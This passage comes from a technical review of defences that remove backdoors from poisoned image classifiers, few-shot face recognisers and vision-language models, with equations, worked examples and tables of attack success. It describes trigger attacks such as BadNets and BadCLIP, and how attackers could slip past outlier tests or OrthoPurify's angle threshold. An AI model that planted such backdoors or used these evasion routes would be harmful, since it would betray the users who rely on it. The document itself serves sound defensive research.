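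For each class k, they calculate the shortest shift s that would make the model assign every clean image to that class. Write φ(xᵢ) for the features of image i, and w_k and w_j for the classifier's weights for classes k and j. The shift minimises ½‖s‖² under the condition

(w_k − w_j)·(s + φ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0, for every image i and every other class j

This means that, after the shift, class k scores at least as high as any other class on every image. For each other class, only the image hardest to shift toward class k matters, so a problem with C classes has C − 1 conditions, however many images the user has. Standard software solves this problem quickly.

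If the weights of two classes differ by (3, 4) and the most resistant image scores 10 points too low for the target, the shortest sufficient shift is (1.2, 1.6), because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Its length is 2. A sufficient shift in any other direction would be longer.

The next step is to find the attacker's target class. Training on triggered images tends to bring the target's decision boundary closer to clean images of other classes, so the target should need an unusually short shift. Iwahana and colleagues give each class a standard score (how many standard deviations its shift length is from the average). On CIFAR-10, they flag any class that scores below −2. With a BadNets backdoor, the target scored −2.35 and the next lowest class −0.44. In a model without a backdoor, the lowest score was −1.48.

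Finally, they fine-tune the model with the loss

L = ℓ(Wφ(x) + b, y) + βℓ(W(φ(x) + s) + b, y)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, s is the target's shift, and W and b are the classifier's weights and biases. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second requires the model to give the correct label even after the shift, and β sets how much this counts.

Iwahana and colleagues' argument for using the shortest shift is only partly convincing. They reason that triggers barely alter the image, so their effect on the features must also be small. But a faint pattern can change the features a lot, which is what makes evasion attacks possible. The better evidence is that the estimated shift correlated strongly with the actual trigger's shift on CIFAR-10.

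With 5% of the training data and a poisoning rate of 10%, the method lowered the average success rate of six attacks to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. A BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 still worked 10.9% of the time. The method assumes a single target class, so an attacker with several targets might avoid the outlier test.

Iwahana and colleagues also used the estimated shift to identify suspicious features and remove them from the network. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 37.7%. When they fine-tuned the model on clean data to recover its accuracy, the rate returned to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore undo an earlier repair, even when all the examples are clean.

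### Comparing the results

The table gives average results on conventional classifiers. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on new images of the model's original training classes. Rows from different groups aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and poisoning rates differ.

| Method | Tested by | Network and data | Clean examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
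|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Zhu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 95.7% → 38.8% | 91.2% → 91.8% |
| FT-SAM | Zhu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 95.7% → 2.5% | 91.2% → 92.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Min and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1% | 89.9% → 74.4% | 94.7% → 92.6% |
| Feature shift tuning | Min and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 5% | 87.8% → 0.5% | 94.1% → 93.1% |
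| FT-SAM | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 99.7% → 2.0% | 93.7% → 92.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 99.7% → 39.9% | 93.7% → 93.4% |
| Representation-shift removal | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 99.7% → 2.4% | 93.7% → 92.2% |
| FT-SAM | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, GTSRB | 5% of the training set | 10% | 99.0% → 34.1% | 94.2% → 94.6% |
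| Feature shift tuning | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, GTSRB | 5% of the training set | 10% | 99.0% → 35.5% | 94.2% → 89.7% |
| Representation-shift removal | Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, GTSRB | 5% of the training set | 10% | 99.0% → 2.4% | 94.2% → 93.9% |

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM did slightly better than representation-shift removal on both measures, even in the paper that introduced the newer method. Representation-shift removal did better on traffic signs, where FT-SAM left a BadNets patch working 100% of the time. It's unknown whether representation-shift removal also works at low poisoning rates, since its main tests used only a 10% rate.

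Results for feature shift tuning conflict. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the paper that introduced it reports an attack success rate of 0.01%, while Iwahana and colleagues report 100%. Both used ResNet-18 and set α to 0.2. One visible difference is the patch, a checkerboard in the first test and a sunflower in the second. The second test also used more clean images, so a lack of data can't explain the failure.

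FT-SAM also did worse when Min and colleagues, who developed a rival method, tested it. The original code wasn't yet public, so they wrote a simplified version, and they had to raise ρ from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10. Even then, the attack success rate averaged 22.1% at their lower poisoning rates. The simplification and the lower poisoning rates may each be partly responsible.

*TARE* (2026) finds the same kind of inconsistency in ordinary fine-tuning, and concludes that whether a defence removes a backdoor depends on the experimental setting, not the method. The fine-tuning defence in BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attack and defence code, left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on BackdoorBench's own backdoored models but 36.9% on those made for *TARE*. It failed in all eight runs against a second attack. A low average in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that a method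 will clean a particular downloaded model.

As with δ in the partial random reset, users can't tune these settings properly without knowing the trigger. For example, Iwahana and colleagues used a higher β on GTSRB because lower values left some attacks working.

### What carries over to 25 photographs

In all these tests, the clean examples came from classes the model already knew, so fine-tuning only had to preserve an existing skill while removing the backdoor. But the household's model has to learn five new faces from the same 25 photographs used for the repair. It therefore has some errors to correct at first, but with so few photographs it soon fits them, and the gradients vanish again.

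FT-SAM needs the fewest changes. Its two-part update requires only labelled examples and gradients, so it can replace the ordinary update when a MAML or Reptile model adapts. Each step takes about twice as long, which hardly matters for a small network and 25 images. However, FT-SAM chooses its disturbance using errors on those 25 photographs alone, so the model may become robust on them while its features get worse for other pictures of the same people. No one appears to have checked whether large weights are also a sign of the backdoor in a network trained by Reptile.

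Feature shift tuning is harder to transfer because it needs a compromised classifier to move away from. In a few-shot learner, the received classifier isn't tied to particular residents, so penalising similarity to it would push the new one away from an arbitrary starting point. One untested option is to adapt the received model normally first and use the resulting classifier as w₀. That classifier links the region where the hat places an intruder to the targeted resident, so moving away from it would make sense. For a prototypical network, the old prototypes could serve the same purpose, though this is also untested.

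Feature shift tuning is still worth trying because Min and colleagues report an overall attack success rate below 2% on CIFAR-10 with only 50 clean images. That is an average of five per class, the same as in the household's 5-way 5-shot task. But their network had already learned the ten classes from tens of thousands of images, so tuning only had to rearrange existing features.

Representation-shift removal only partly transfers to few-shot learners. The shifts are easy to calculate because five classes give only four conditions. But those conditions come from the most resistant of 25 photographs, and a larger collection would probably contain more resistant ones. The estimated shift may therefore be too short to imitate the trigger on a new photograph.

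The outlier test fails with five classes. Suppose the shifts for four residents have length 10 and the fifth has length 1. The average is 8.2 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the fifth resident scores −2. No set of five lengths can produce a lower score, so flagging only scores below −2 never identifies a target, however obvious the backdoor. A less strict threshold is possible, but the researchers' results with 10 or more classes don't show where to set it.

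The user can skip the test and train against a randomly chosen resident's shift at each step. When Iwahana and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 4.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.6%. However, their classifier came from the attacker's training, so its boundaries contained information about the backdoor. The household would build its classifier from its own 25 clean photographs, and the shortest way across that classifier's boundaries may have little to do with how the hat changes the features.

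## How many clean examples are needed, and of what kind?

Papers on backdoor removal often assume that the user has a small clean dataset, usually 5% of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 5% is 2,500, or 250 for each of its ten classes. ImageNet-1K has over a million images in 1,000 classes, so 5% is more than 50,000. A user with a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 images, five per class.

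The 2,500 images usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the model already classifies nearly all of them correctly. But the household's photographs come from its own camera and show people who are not in the training data.

### Five kinds of clean data

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, kept the number of clean images at 5% and varied where they came from. For CIFAR-10 they trained infected models on 95% of the training set, held back the other 5%, and compared five clean sets:

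- training images the model had already seen, chosen with perfect knowledge of which ones the attacker had left alone
- the images held back from training
- images with altered brightness, a change the model had never met in training
- synthetic images from generative models
- external photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size and sorted into its ten classes

The experiments used seven attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training images, and seven cleaning methods. Two of the methods change the model only slightly. Adversarial neuron pruning switches off neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and NPD inserts a small layer that filters the features. The other five are ordinary fine-tuning and four variants of it: FT-SAM, feature shift tuning, NAD (in which a second network guides the training) and SAU (which trains the model against simulated triggers).

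Images from the training set preserved accuracy best with every method, but they didn't always remove the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on them had trouble removing backdoors that used the faint Blended trigger, and unseen images helped most in this case. The likely reason is the vanishing gradient that FT-SAM also tries to overcome. Unfamiliar images produce errors, and correcting those errors moves the weights further from their infected starting point, but also away from what the model had learned about its original images.

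The table shows how this lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after six of the methods have cleaned a model backdoored with a BadNets patch. The last column is for external photographs after a correction called input calibration.

| Method | Held back | Altered brightness | Synthetic | External | External, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
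| NPD | 87.9% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Feature shift tuning | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% | 84.0% |

Altered brightness and synthetic images did little harm, and SAU even did better with them. With external photographs, ordinary fine-tuning lost 12 points, FT-SAM more than 10, and NPD less than 4. Wei and colleagues conclude that methods which change the model less are less sensitive to the kind of data. NPD's result fits this well, but adversarial neuron pruning lost about six points, hardly better than SAU's seven.

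These figures show the drawback of unfamiliar images, but they don't show whether such images remove more of a backdoor. The BadNets patch was easy to remove, with a success rate below 3.3% in every case. Against the Blended trigger, FT-SAM with external photographs left a success rate of 10.1%. Zhu and colleagues got 4.9% using familiar images with the same method and type of network, so unfamiliar data don't reliably remove more of a backdoor.

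### Calibrating unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy by adjusting the images before training on them. Their method, guided input calibration, works like an evasion attack in reverse, because it computes a faint disturbance that makes the model more confident of the correct label. With f for the infected model, x for an image and y for its label, the method finds

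min_ε ℓ(f(x + ε), y), with no entry of ε larger than 0.1

where ℓ is the classification loss. Each image gets its own disturbance, which starts at zero and takes 100 steps of training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is a tenth of the full range. The user then cleans the model with the adjusted images. The method needs no original training images for comparison, because the infected model itself indicates what it expects to see.

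With external photographs, calibration raised accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. For FT-SAM, *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* reports accuracy gains of 4 to 8 points across six attacks. Attack success rose in five of the six cases, but by less than one point each time. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images had left the model only 15% to 22% accurate, and calibration raised this to between 40% and 45%.

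The theoretical argument for calibration is weaker. It takes two images to which a two-class model assigns the same confidence p, one adjusted and one from the training set, and limits how far apart their features can be:

distance² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²)(log((1 − p)/p))²

Here M is the maximum length of a feature list, and ‖W‖ is the length of the classifier's weights. If M is 5 and ‖W‖ is 1, the limit is 10 at 50% confidence and 6 at 98%. Two feature lists of length 5 can't be more than 10 apart anyway, so the guarantee is weak. Plots of the features are better evidence, since they show the adjusted photographs moving close to the training images.

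Using an infected model as the guide also risks strengthening the backdoor. The quickest way to raise the model's confidence in a photograph of the target class may be to add something like the trigger, and the model would then be trained on that photograph. For this reason, Wei and colleagues limit how much each image can change, and they report that the adjusted images don't look poisoned.

### Removing a few neurons

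The other way to manage with little data is to get more out of each image. In the earlier two-feature example, clean images couldn't weaken the trigger because the trigger feature was zero in all of them. If the user could reconstruct the trigger, they could add it to their own clean images and see which parts of the model respond.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, do this with as little as one image per class. For each class c, they look for a pattern T and a mask M that turn any clean image a into an image the model assigns to c:

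a_c = (1 − M)⊙a + M⊙T

The mask determines where the pattern appears and how strongly, and the search favours small masks. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so the search should find an unusually small mask for that class.

The next step is to find the neurons responsible. Suppose a model has three neurons, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough to make the trigger work, and C is irrelevant. Switching off only A or only B leaves attack success at 100%, so testing one neuron at a time would miss both. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of removing a neuron over every possible order of removal. Removing whichever of A and B comes second causes the whole drop from 100% to 0%. Each is second in half of the orders, so A and B score 50 points each and C scores zero.

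A real network has too many neurons to try every order, so Guan and colleagues sample about 50 orders. They ignore the rest of an order once attack success drops below a threshold such as 20%, and they place the most suspicious neurons near the front more often. Of the 50 neurons this procedure ranked highest, 46 were also in the top 70 of a calculation with 5,000 orders. The user then removes the highest-scoring neurons and fine-tunes briefly.

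Fine-tuning overfits because it adjusts every weight using only a few images. This pruning method instead uses those images to test many combinations of neurons and choose only which 1% or so to remove. With ten CIFAR-10 images, it cut the success rate of a BadNets patch from 99.6% to 0.06%, while accuracy fell by less than half a point, to 85.6%. With the same ten images, Neural Cleanse, which also reconstructs the trigger but then retrains the model, left the patch working 46.3% of the time.

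In one test, which resembles the door camera, the model recognised faces from YouTube videos and the trigger was a pair of glasses. Cleaning the model with one photograph per person reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.6%, and accuracy from 98.4% to 95.9%. The reconstructed triggers often differed from the real ones in colour and shape, but they were close enough to identify the right neurons. The whole procedure took about 21 minutes on one graphics card for traffic signs.

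Guan and colleagues also tried the method with no clean images, using substitutes generated from the averages and variances that the network's normalisation layers had recorded during training. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0.9%, and accuracy dropped by 3.5 points.

### Masking individual weights

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, shrink individual weights instead of removing whole neurons. Their method multiplies each weight in θ by its own entry in a mask m, a number between 0 and 1. It solves

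min_m αL(f(x; m⊙θ), y) + β max_Δ L(f(x + Δ; m⊙θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁, with ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ

Δ is a single disturbance added to every image, and it stands in for the unknown trigger. The program first looks for the Δ that causes the most errors, then adjusts the mask so that the model classifies the images correctly both with and without it. It repeats the two steps many times. The last term of the formula pushes the mask towards zero. (In the printed algorithm, the signs of both updates are the wrong way round.)

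In the two-feature example, the infected weights are 2 for the ordinary evidence and 6 for the trigger. If a disturbance switches on the trigger feature in an image of another class, the score is −2 + 6 = 4. The image is misclassified, so the mask on the trigger weight now receives a gradient. Once the mask has shrunk to 0.3, the score is −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 and the backdoor no longer works.

The next table compares this with two other methods on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch. I-BAU also searches for a disturbance that works on every image, but it retrains all the weights to resist that disturbance. The model began with an attack success rate of 97.9% and an accuracy of 87.8%. Each cell gives attack success first, then clean accuracy.

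| Clean images | I-BAU | Adversarial neuron pruning | Weight masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.3% / 86.4% | 10.2% / 85.6% | 10.5% / 86.9% |
| 500 | 35.6% / 84.9% | 11.2% / 83.4% | 12.1% / 83.6% |
| 200 | 83.9% / 82.4% | 11.5% / 83.5% | 10.9% / 84.3% |
| 100 | 97.8% / 78.8% | 11.4% / 81.5% | 11.1% / 83.6% |
| 50 | 98.9% / 73.8% | 11.2% / 81.1% | 11.4% / 80.5% |
| 10 | 97.3% / 60.2% | 32.8% / 60.4% | 9.0% / 76.5% |

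Chai and Chen expect a sound model to assign about a tenth of triggered images to the target, so a rate of about 10% means the backdoor is gone. It is therefore no worse than the 0.06% that Guan and colleagues report, which they must have measured differently.

Imitating the trigger isn't enough to remove a backdoor. I-BAU does this, but when it retrained every weight on 100 images or fewer, it damaged the model and left the backdoor intact. A mask can only weaken existing parts of the network, so it is less able to overfit.

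With one image per class, cleaning lowered average accuracy over five attacks from 88% to 75%, which Chai and Chen too generously call a "minimal performance drop". Shapley pruning lost far less accuracy with the same number of images, but the two groups used different networks and attacks, so the comparison isn't fair. One nearly invisible trigger still worked 25.7% of the time after cleaning with 50 images, but only 10.2% with ten. Using fewer images can't really be better, so chance must have affected these results a lot.

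In a small network, shrinking weights preserves accuracy clearly better than removing neurons. On a network with six convolutional layers and the same patch, neuron pruning with 50 images reduced accuracy from 86% to 50%, while weight masking left it at 73%. Chen and colleagues' few-shot learner had only four layers of 64 filters each. Removing 1% of those filters would mean removing two or three, and it isn't known whether the backdoor in such a network is concentrated in so few.

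### What newer comparisons add

The main recent comparisons leave out both Shapley pruning and weight masking, so the evidence for these methods still comes mostly from their designers. Wei and colleagues mention weight masking but don't test it. They cite broader evaluations as evidence that reliable cleaning still needs enough clean data. One of these, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), tested 16 methods in 122,236 experiments, covering 288 attack scenarios and three amounts of clean data.

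Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% tested on the much harder ImageNet-1K. They then ran 16 defences themselves. On ImageNet-1K, only one combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate, and it works by screening the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model can't do. I-BAU was among those that severely reduced accuracy. Guan and colleagues tested on faces and traffic signs as well as CIFAR-10, but neither they nor Chai and Chen used a dataset on the scale of ImageNet-1K.

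*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method for very small clean sets, tested with as few as ten CIFAR-10 images. Without reconstructing a trigger, the method first trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to guessing. The class that the damaged copy then favours is probably the attacker's target. The method next trains the original model so that, on clean images of every other class, the target's score is at least a margin m₁ below the best competing score. Finally, it removes the features whose links to the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the model.

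The two-feature example shows why a clean image has more effect when training uses a margin. An image of something else scores −2, where the ordinary loss is already low, so its gradient is small. With a margin of 10, the score has to fall to −10, and the penalty's gradient stays the same at every step until it does. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary evidence outweighs the trigger after about 40 steps, compared with about 4,000 under ordinary training. But a margin of 3 would leave the trigger working, because the trigger adds 6 to the score.

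Experiments show the same dependence on the margin. Yang and colleagues used 0.6% clean data and a low learning rate so that ordinary fine-tuning would fail. Ordinary fine-tuning left a BadNets patch working 92.7% of the time. Adding a margin of 1 lowered the rate to 69.6%, a margin of 5 to 36.0% and a margin of 10 to 4.8%. A further term that stabilises the other classes brought it down to 0.7%. In the main tests, the complete method with 1% clean data lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by half a point. They report attack success of about 0.5% even with ten images, though accuracy improved as they added more.

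The same paper gives another reason not to trust a single set of results. After I-BAU with 1% clean data, a BadNets patch worked only 4.4% of the time. In Chai and Chen's tests, it still worked 35.6% of the time after I-BAU with 500 images, also 1% of the training set.

### When the user's classes are new

In all of these experiments, the clean images showed classes that the model had already learned. Even the external photographs from ImageNet showed the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Few-shot learners, however, are designed for users whose images show new classes. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they too measured the backdoor on tasks drawn from the meta-training classes. We can therefore only infer what these methods would do for the household.

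Unfamiliar images might help at first, because the model makes errors on them that training can correct. Wei and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on the original classes, but the household needs only the general features that distinguish new faces, and these may degrade first. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with much larger steps on Omniglot, accuracy fell far more on new characters than on familiar ones.

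The camera may affect how unfamiliar the photographs are to the model more than the people in them do. For a model trained on thousands of faces, a sharp portrait of a stranger should be fairly similar to its training data. A dim, tilted picture from a door camera could differ from that data as much as the ImageNet photographs differed from a CIFAR-10 model's. Input calibration might reduce that difference, but it needs a classifier that already has an output for each resident. The household would first have to train one on the same 25 photographs, and that classifier would soon fit them so well that there was little left to calibrate.

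Trigger reconstruction has a similar problem. A classifier that has learned to recognise Ana from five photographs may rely on her glasses, so the smallest pattern that makes it label everyone as Ana could be a pair of glasses, even without an attack. Removing the neurons that respond to that pattern would make the model worse at recognising her. Guan and colleagues' test for an unusually small mask can't distinguish this case from a backdoor, because it fails with five classes, as does the outlier test in representation-shift removal. Under their formula, no mask can be more than 1.35 standard deviations below the median, which is short of the usual 1.96 threshold for 95% confidence. Weight masking avoids this test because it doesn't need to identify a target.

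The trigger may also work on only one person. Abad and colleagues distinguish backdoors that a trigger activates on any image from those it activates only on images of a particular class. In the celebrity experiments, the attacker trained on photographs of one man in a cowboy hat. If the hat has no effect on anyone else, adding it to the residents' photographs won't reveal the backdoor, and both Shapley pruning and weight masking would search for a pattern that doesn't exist.

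The household has an advantage over the owner of an ordinary classifier because its clean images don't all have to show its own residents. It could build thousands of small practice tasks from a public collection of faces and learn a weight mask that keeps the model accurate on all of them, with and without a disturbance. Chen and colleagues gained little from extra practice after a reset, but they used ordinary training, with nothing to imitate the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried combining practice tasks with a mask learned under disturbance.

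## Can large pretrained models be cleaned with a few examples?

The small networks in the founding experiments were trained on thousands of small tasks so that they could adapt to new ones. Today's few-shot learners are usually large pretrained models, which have learned from millions of images or a great deal of text and need little further training for a new task. Some users train an adapter, a small module added to the model, and leave the rest fixed. Others train a prompt, a short list of numbers that goes into the model with every input. A language model can also pick up a task without further training from a few labelled examples in its text input.

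Large models are harder to clean because a handful of examples gives little guidance on how to change hundreds of millions of weights. They are easier to clean when the developer has published the original weights, as many do, because someone who receives a version modified by a third party can often download the original and work out exactly what changed. A household whose model comes from a poisoned federation has no clean original to compare it with.

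### Comparing a suspect model with the original

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this advantage in a method called OrthoPurify. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues behind logit-margin repulsion.) The models it cleans caption images and answer questions about them. An image encoder turns the picture into features, an adapter converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, on 3,000 examples. In most of the experiments, about a tenth of these examples contain a trigger and train the model to output "you have been hacked lol".

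A layer of the adapter multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights W. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones gives the update, ΔW_bd = W_bd − W_pre. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this update into parts that each respond to one direction in the input features, meaning one combination of them. It also ranks the directions by how strongly the update responds to them.

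To learn what a harmless update would look like, the defender also fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, 16 at a time. This is far too little to finish training, but Yang and colleagues found that the main directions settle almost at once. After two steps, the suspicious directions found with the short run nearly matched those found with a fully trained clean model, with cosine similarity above 0.97.

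OrthoPurify then takes the ten strongest directions of each update, V_bd for the suspect one and V_pb for the harmless one, and calculates the principal angles θᵢ between them:

V_bdᵀ V_pb = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) Qᵀ

With one direction on each side, this is the ordinary angle between two lines. With ten, the calculation finds the closest match between the two sets, then the next closest at right angles to it, and so on. A small angle means that both updates use the direction. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models tested, most angles were below 30° when the researchers compared five directions, but one was above 70° for every attack. OrthoPurify treats any direction beyond 50° as part of the backdoor, collects these in a matrix D, and removes them from the update:

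W_pur = W_bd − ΔW_bd D Dᵀ

Suppose a layer has two input features, ordinary evidence and the trigger, and two outputs. The suspect update is

ΔW_bd = [2 0; 0 6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first output gains twice the ordinary evidence, and the second gains six times the trigger. The strongest input direction is therefore (0, 1), the trigger. A few steps on clean examples change only the response to ordinary evidence, so the strongest harmless direction is (1, 0). Comparing one direction from each update gives an angle of 90°. D is then (0, 1), and the subtraction leaves [2 0; 0 0]. The trigger's weight has gone from 6 to 0 in one step, although the clean examples gave it no gradient.

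Real directions are rarely this simple. If the suspect direction were (0.6, 0.8), its angle to (1, 0) would be 53°, and removing it would also remove some of the response to ordinary evidence. If it were (0.8, 0.6), the angle would be 37°, and the direction would be kept, including its response to the trigger.

#### Results against fine-tuning with more data

Yang and colleagues used 1,000 examples for clean fine-tuning, about 16 times as many as they used for OrthoPurify. The table shows their results for captions by LLaVA-1.5. CIDEr, the caption score, measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

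| Attack | Attack success, received | Clean fine-tuning | OrthoPurify | Caption score, received | Clean fine-tuning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0% | 121.5 | 134.6 | 125.9 |
| Blended | 97.9% | 93.2% | 0% | 130.0 | 137.2 | 131.8 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 98.6% | 96.3% | 0% | 121.5 | 129.8 | 126.2 |
| ISSBA (different trigger per image) | 98.4% | 83.6% | 0% | 126.7 | 135.9 | 125.1 |
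| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 0% | 107.7 | 128.2 | 130.1 |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0% | 117.4 | 127.6 | 121.8 |

Clean fine-tuning left attack success above 83% in five of the six cases, while OrthoPurify reduced it to zero in all six. Each rate comes from 512 test images, so the true rate behind a measured zero could be as high as about 0.6%. Clean fine-tuning produced better captions in five cases, presumably because the model learned from the extra examples.

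On Qwen3-VL, the other model, clean fine-tuning sometimes removed the attack by ruining the model. Against a Blended trigger in question answering, it cut attack success from 97.5% to 0.2% but also cut the accuracy score from 83.56 to 8.66. OrthoPurify cut attack success to zero and scored 86.00 on accuracy. The comparison may understate how well fine-tuning can work, since the paper gives a single learning rate for both models and a lower one might have done less damage.

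The other three baselines used different amounts of data. Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then retrains, used 1,000 examples. Adversarial neuron pruning used 500 on LLaVA and 128 on Qwen3-VL, and a method that prunes channels with unusually large weights used none. All three were unreliable, so having too few examples doesn't explain why they did worse than OrthoPurify.

OrthoPurify depends on removing the right directions. Against the BadNets patch on LLaVA, it removed three of the layer's ten strongest directions. Removing three at random left an average attack success rate of 70.7%, and the rate varied widely between draws. Removing the three that best matched the harmless update left the rate at 83.8% and lowered the caption score to 112.7.

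OrthoPurify can still reduce accuracy. On a LLaVA model attacked with VLOOD, it lowered the question-answering score from 70.2 to 61.4. Yang and colleagues describe the harm as negligible and recommend the method as a precaution for models that may not be infected. Yet it lowered the question-answering score of an uninfected LLaVA model from 71.0 to 66.9, although it raised the caption score.

#### The original weights must be clean

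OrthoPurify can't remove a backdoor that was already in the original weights. Such a backdoor is in both W_pre and W_bd, so the subtraction that produces ΔW_bd cancels it out. The method therefore suits only users who trust the published model but not the person who adapted it.

A user with trustworthy original weights could also more simply discard the suspect update and adapt the original on their own examples. The suspect update is worth keeping only if it contains learning that 64 examples can't replace. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the original model performs as released or after the eight clean steps, so it's unclear how much accuracy OrthoPurify preserves compared with starting again.

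The clean examples can be few and don't have to match the supplier's data. Eight were enough to eliminate four attacks on LLaVA. In another test, the researchers used question-answering examples to build the harmless update for a captioning model. Attack success fell to zero for both attacks tested, and the caption scores were within about two points of the infected model's. This is encouraging for few-shot learning, where the user's task usually differs from the supplier's. A household with a face model built on a trusted public one could perhaps clean it with its 25 photographs and then adapt it, but nobody has tested this on new classes.

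The default 50° threshold works only if the attacker doesn't plan around it. Yang and colleagues trained an attack with a penalty for leaving the harmless directions, and it still succeeded more than 91% of the time at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20° stopped the attack and kept caption scores similar. They suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves clean accuracy, which users can measure.

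### Learned prompts for image-text models

CLIP, an image-text model, classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picking the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is much like a matching network, but with phrases instead of labelled photographs. Two repair methods freeze all of CLIP's weights and train only a prompt. Unlike OrthoPurify, they don't need a copy of the original model.

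#### Pushing the image features away

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, add 50 learned vectors to the input of each later layer of the image encoder. Ordinary prompt tuning would choose these vectors to classify the clean examples correctly. That left the strongest attack, BadCLIP, working 98.1% of the time, because clean images contain no trigger and give the prompt nothing to suppress. The repulsive version adds a second term:

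L = L_CE + αL_FR

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_FR is the average cosine similarity between the image's new features and those the infected model gave it, measured at each of the later layers. Lowering L_FR pushes the features away from their old values, and α, which is 2 in the main tests, controls the strength of this effect.

Training on the second term alone would disrupt everything the model has learned. The classification loss preserves whatever helps to tell the user's classes apart, but not the response to the trigger, which is useless on clean images. Zhang and colleagues argue that CLIP is easy to backdoor because it has learned many features that a given task doesn't need, and a trigger can shift the result through them. Adding the second term lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 98.1% to 2.8%. Clean accuracy was 61.8%, about the same as before the repair but 2.5 points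 lower than with ordinary prompt tuning.

The repair doesn't make CLIP resistant to tampering in general. When Zhang and colleagues tried an evasion attack, accuracy was 4.1% with the repair and 4.4% without it.

#### Changing what the text matches

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the image features unchanged. Its method, class-wise prompt tuning, gives each class name its own four learned vectors, which change the text features and therefore the boundaries between classes.

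Suppose all features lie on a circle. Images of bananas are at 0° and images of dogs at 90°, and a trigger moves dogs to 30°. If the text for "banana" is at 0° and the text for "dog" is at 90°, the boundary is at 45°, so the model labels a triggered dog as a banana. If training moves the banana text to −40° and the dog text to 80°, the boundary moves to 20°. The triggered dog is now closer to "dog", and ordinary images keep their correct labels. The trigger still moves dog images to 30°, but this no longer changes their label.

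Changing the text can clean the model only if the features of triggered images stay some distance from those of real images of the target class, such as bananas. Kong and colleagues found such a gap when they plotted the features of a model infected with BadCLIP. But Min and colleagues found that small classifiers mixed the two groups together when lightly poisoned. If a large pretrained model did the same, no change to the text could separate them.

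Because the trigger is unknown, the training uses a stand-in. For each clean image, the program picks the most similar wrong class and computes a slight change to the image that moves its features away from where they started and towards those of a real image from that class. It then trains the text vectors to give both the original and the altered image the correct label. The BadCLIP attack still worked 0.5% of the time when the program aimed for the most distant real image in the class, compared with 7.6% for a random one and 24.7% for the nearest.

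When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CLIP's frozen features without such a stand-in, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time.

#### How many images is "few"?

The next table gives attack success on ImageNet, with bananas as the target class. CleanCLIP is an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole model. The two groups used different image encoders, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

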